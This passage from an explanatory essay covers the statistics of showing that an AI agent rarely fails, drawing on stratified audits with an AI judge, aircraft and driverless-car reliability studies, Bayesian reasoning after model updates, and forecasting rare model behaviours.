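Correcting for the judge's error rates doesn't help much here. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the judge's measured true-acceptance rate shifts the corrected failure rate by 0.13 points, more than the 0.1% failure rate the company wants to measure. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.1 points, the company would need about 324,000 labelled successes just to measure the true-acceptance rate, over a hundred times as many labels as the direct test needs.

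*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that checking whether a model's confidence is well calibrated also gets harder as errors become rarer, and that methods without true labels, including judges, can be badly wrong in the worst case.

A judge can still help experts decide where to look, as complaints did in an earlier example. In a stratified audit, experts label a random sample from each group of attempts, here those the judge flagged and those it accepted, and a larger share of the flagged group. The estimated failure rate is

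f̂ = Σ (group's share of all attempts × share of its labelled attempts that failed)

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 payments in a month and 100 of them are wrong. The judge flags 5,075 payments, including 80 of the wrong ones, and accepts the other 94,925. If experts label 3,000 payments chosen at random, they will find about three wrong ones. If they instead label 1,000 flagged payments and 2,000 accepted ones, they will find about 16, most likely all in the flagged group. The failure rate estimated from this stratified sample is about as precise as one from 7,400 random labels.

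The accepted group accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. If experts find no failures among its 2,000 labelled payments, up to 0.15% of the group, or 142 payments, could still be wrong. Without any labels from this group, the company would never find the failures that the judge accepts. Even if every flagged payment were correct, the company would need about 2,840 labels from the accepted group to show that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong. The judge therefore makes the estimate more precise but hardly reduces the number of labels needed to show that the failure rate is low, unless the company assumes that the judge catches a certain share of failures.

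The estimate is valid even if the judge is inaccurate, because its validity comes from the random sampling within each group and the weights. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains this for groups based on a model's confidence. Poorly calibrated confidence is still useful if it separates outputs with different success rates.

Stratifying by task type is useful if the company also needs a claim about a small group. If 2% of payments are in a foreign currency, a random audit of 2,995 payments will include only about 60 of them. Even with no failures among those 60, the upper limit on the group's failure rate is nearly 5%. *ProxyGuard* (2026) makes the same point about rare groups and adds that an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records to find 500 cases from a group this small.

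### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers have long faced this problem with safety-critical systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed a frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They thought this was not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

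They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no knowledge of it, the probability of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without one, which would take one computer about 114,000 years. By the same formula, after 2,995 tasks without failure, the payment agent has an even chance of failing at least once in the next 2,995. This is consistent with the 95% claim, because a failure rate well below 1 in 1,000 can still produce a failure in that many tasks.

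An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but those beliefs need justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process could justify them. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes in ten attempts give only a 92% chance. Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In one program they examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

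Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did similar calculations for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. This would take about 12.5 years with 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate were safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release.

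Driverless cars have since covered much longer distances than was feasible in 2016. Waymo, a driverless taxi service, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 94% fewer than the 50 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Establishing this takes far fewer miles than establishing the 20% reduction in deaths in Kalra and Paddock's example, because the reduction is much larger and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

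This weakens the claim that driving can't provide good evidence of safety, but most of the evidence came after the taxis were in service. It also doesn't establish the taxis' death rate, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

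The mileage needed depends on the outcome measured. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports significantly fewer crashes with injuries after only 5.4 million miles. But a typical driver would average about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even no such crashes would be weak evidence, because a typical driver would have about a 30% chance of having none.

Agents can build up experience faster than cars. A company with 100,000 payments a month gets 2,995 tasks in a day, but experts still have to check whether each one succeeded. Showing that the agent fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million expert labels.

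### What earlier operation proves after an update

An agent can change every few weeks, so a long record may cover several versions of it. If the payment agent has completed 30,000 tasks without failure, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer then updates the model, that estimate may not apply to the new version.

The safest response is to start again and test the new version on 2,995 tasks. This requires no assumption about how similar the two versions are, but a company that updates its agent every month may never finish testing one version before it has to start on the next.

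The company could instead discount the old data. If each old task counts as 5% of a new one, the 30,000 tasks are worth 1,500, and the new version needs only another 1,495 without failure. But the 5% is hard to justify. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that it is better to model the expected change in reliability directly, using expert judgment, and that uncertainty about the change will often outweigh the information from the old system.

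Conservative Bayesian inference makes that judgment explicit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and choosing these probabilities for convenience can imply beliefs nobody holds. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the analysis uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

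In the example, the company might be 95% confident that the update has not raised the failure rate. If it also treats its 95% confidence in the old version as a probability, it can be at least 90% confident that the new version fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. Let θ be this 90%, ε the rate of 1 in 10,000 and f the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000. After n new tasks without failure, the probability that the new version meets the requirement is at least

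θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − f)^n]

For the other 10%, the formula assumes the worst case, in which the new version's failure rate is just above the permitted level and so hardest to detect by testing. The result reaches 95% after 830 tasks. If the update had seriously damaged the agent, for example by making it fail once in 50 tasks, those 830 tasks would almost certainly reveal the problem.

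| Approach | New tasks without failure | What the company has to assume about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 2,995 | Nothing |
| Discount old data to 5% | 1,495 | That 20 old tasks are worth one new one |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 830 | A 95% chance that it did not raise the failure rate |

All three also assume that tasks are independent and that the tests match production. Some methods relax the independence assumption. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a conservative Bayesian approach to tests that may depend on one another.

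The saving depends heavily on confidence in the update. If the company were only 80% confident that the update was harmless, it would need 2,050 tasks instead of 830. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could be confident even in a small repair, since an attempted fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to the damage that fault can do. In a modern example, Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's messages, and the change passed weeks of internal testing before users complained.

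Another approach starts from confidence that the software has no faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Strigini that uses this confidence to justify relying on earlier evidence after a change. Such confidence may be reasonable for a short program that engineers can analyse fully, but it is hard to defend for a language model that may fail at a request it handled correctly the day before.

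### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, but how close the model came to failing may provide more information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast bad behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

One forecasting method estimates, for each test query, the probability p, however small, that the model's answer will show a given behaviour. It converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. The straight line follows from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Extending the line forecasts how likely the behaviour is on the most dangerous query in a larger sample.

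In a hypothetical case, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has halved, from −8 to −4, and the method assumes that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, even though a much larger deployment would include some very risky queries.

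Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts of how common high-risk queries would be were off by a factor of about six on average.

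These errors are large for a company that needs to know whether its agent fails once in 1,000 tasks or once in 10,000. The forecasts are more useful as a warning that a behaviour may appear at scale. They depend on only ten values, so an unusual test sample can change them a lot. A small sample may also miss the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample and did not include distribution shift. If attackers change their methods or customers start asking for something new, the forecasts may no longer apply. Replaying past conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, has the same weakness.

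The method is also harder to use with agents. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. For open-ended answers, they sampled each query 100 to 500 times and searched the results for a keyword. An agent's task may take many steps, and a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good attempts as failures will make every task appear to have at least about a 5% chance of failure.

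*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how often a model fails when it repeats the same task. The paper studies failures that fine-tuning, or additional training, was meant to make rarer. The researchers reverse and exaggerate the effect of that training on the model's word choices until the failure is common enough to measure, then use the measurement to calculate the original rate.

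In one example, a model has to compare two secret codes without revealing information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures before or after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the training helped. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, the method could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of direct measurement. But the method requires the model's full next-word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, which a company that rents a model usually can't get.

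### Frequency and severity

A failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose the payment agent makes a $20 mistake once in 1,000 tasks and sends $50,000 to the wrong account once in 100,000. Over 100,000 tasks, the small mistakes cost about $2,000 and the large one $50,000. If an update halves the rate of small mistakes but doubles the rate of large ones, the overall failure rate falls by almost half while the expected loss nearly doubles.

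Zhao therefore suggests grouping failures by severity when their consequences differ. Each category needs its own evidence. A test of 2,995 tasks has only a 3% chance of including one of the $50,000 mistakes. Showing that these mistakes happen less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without one.

Making a severe failure impossible is often easier than proving that it is rare. If the payment system rejects every transfer above $500 that a person has not approved, the company can test that rule directly, and safety no longer depends on how often the agent tries to send $50,000. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

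A second check on the agent's work can also help, but the company can't simply multiply the two failure rates. If the agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a checking model misses 1% of mistakes, one task in 100,000 will go wrong, provided the checker also misses only 1% of this agent's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. If the checking model misses half of the agent's mistakes because the same tasks are hard for both, one task in 2,000 will go wrong.
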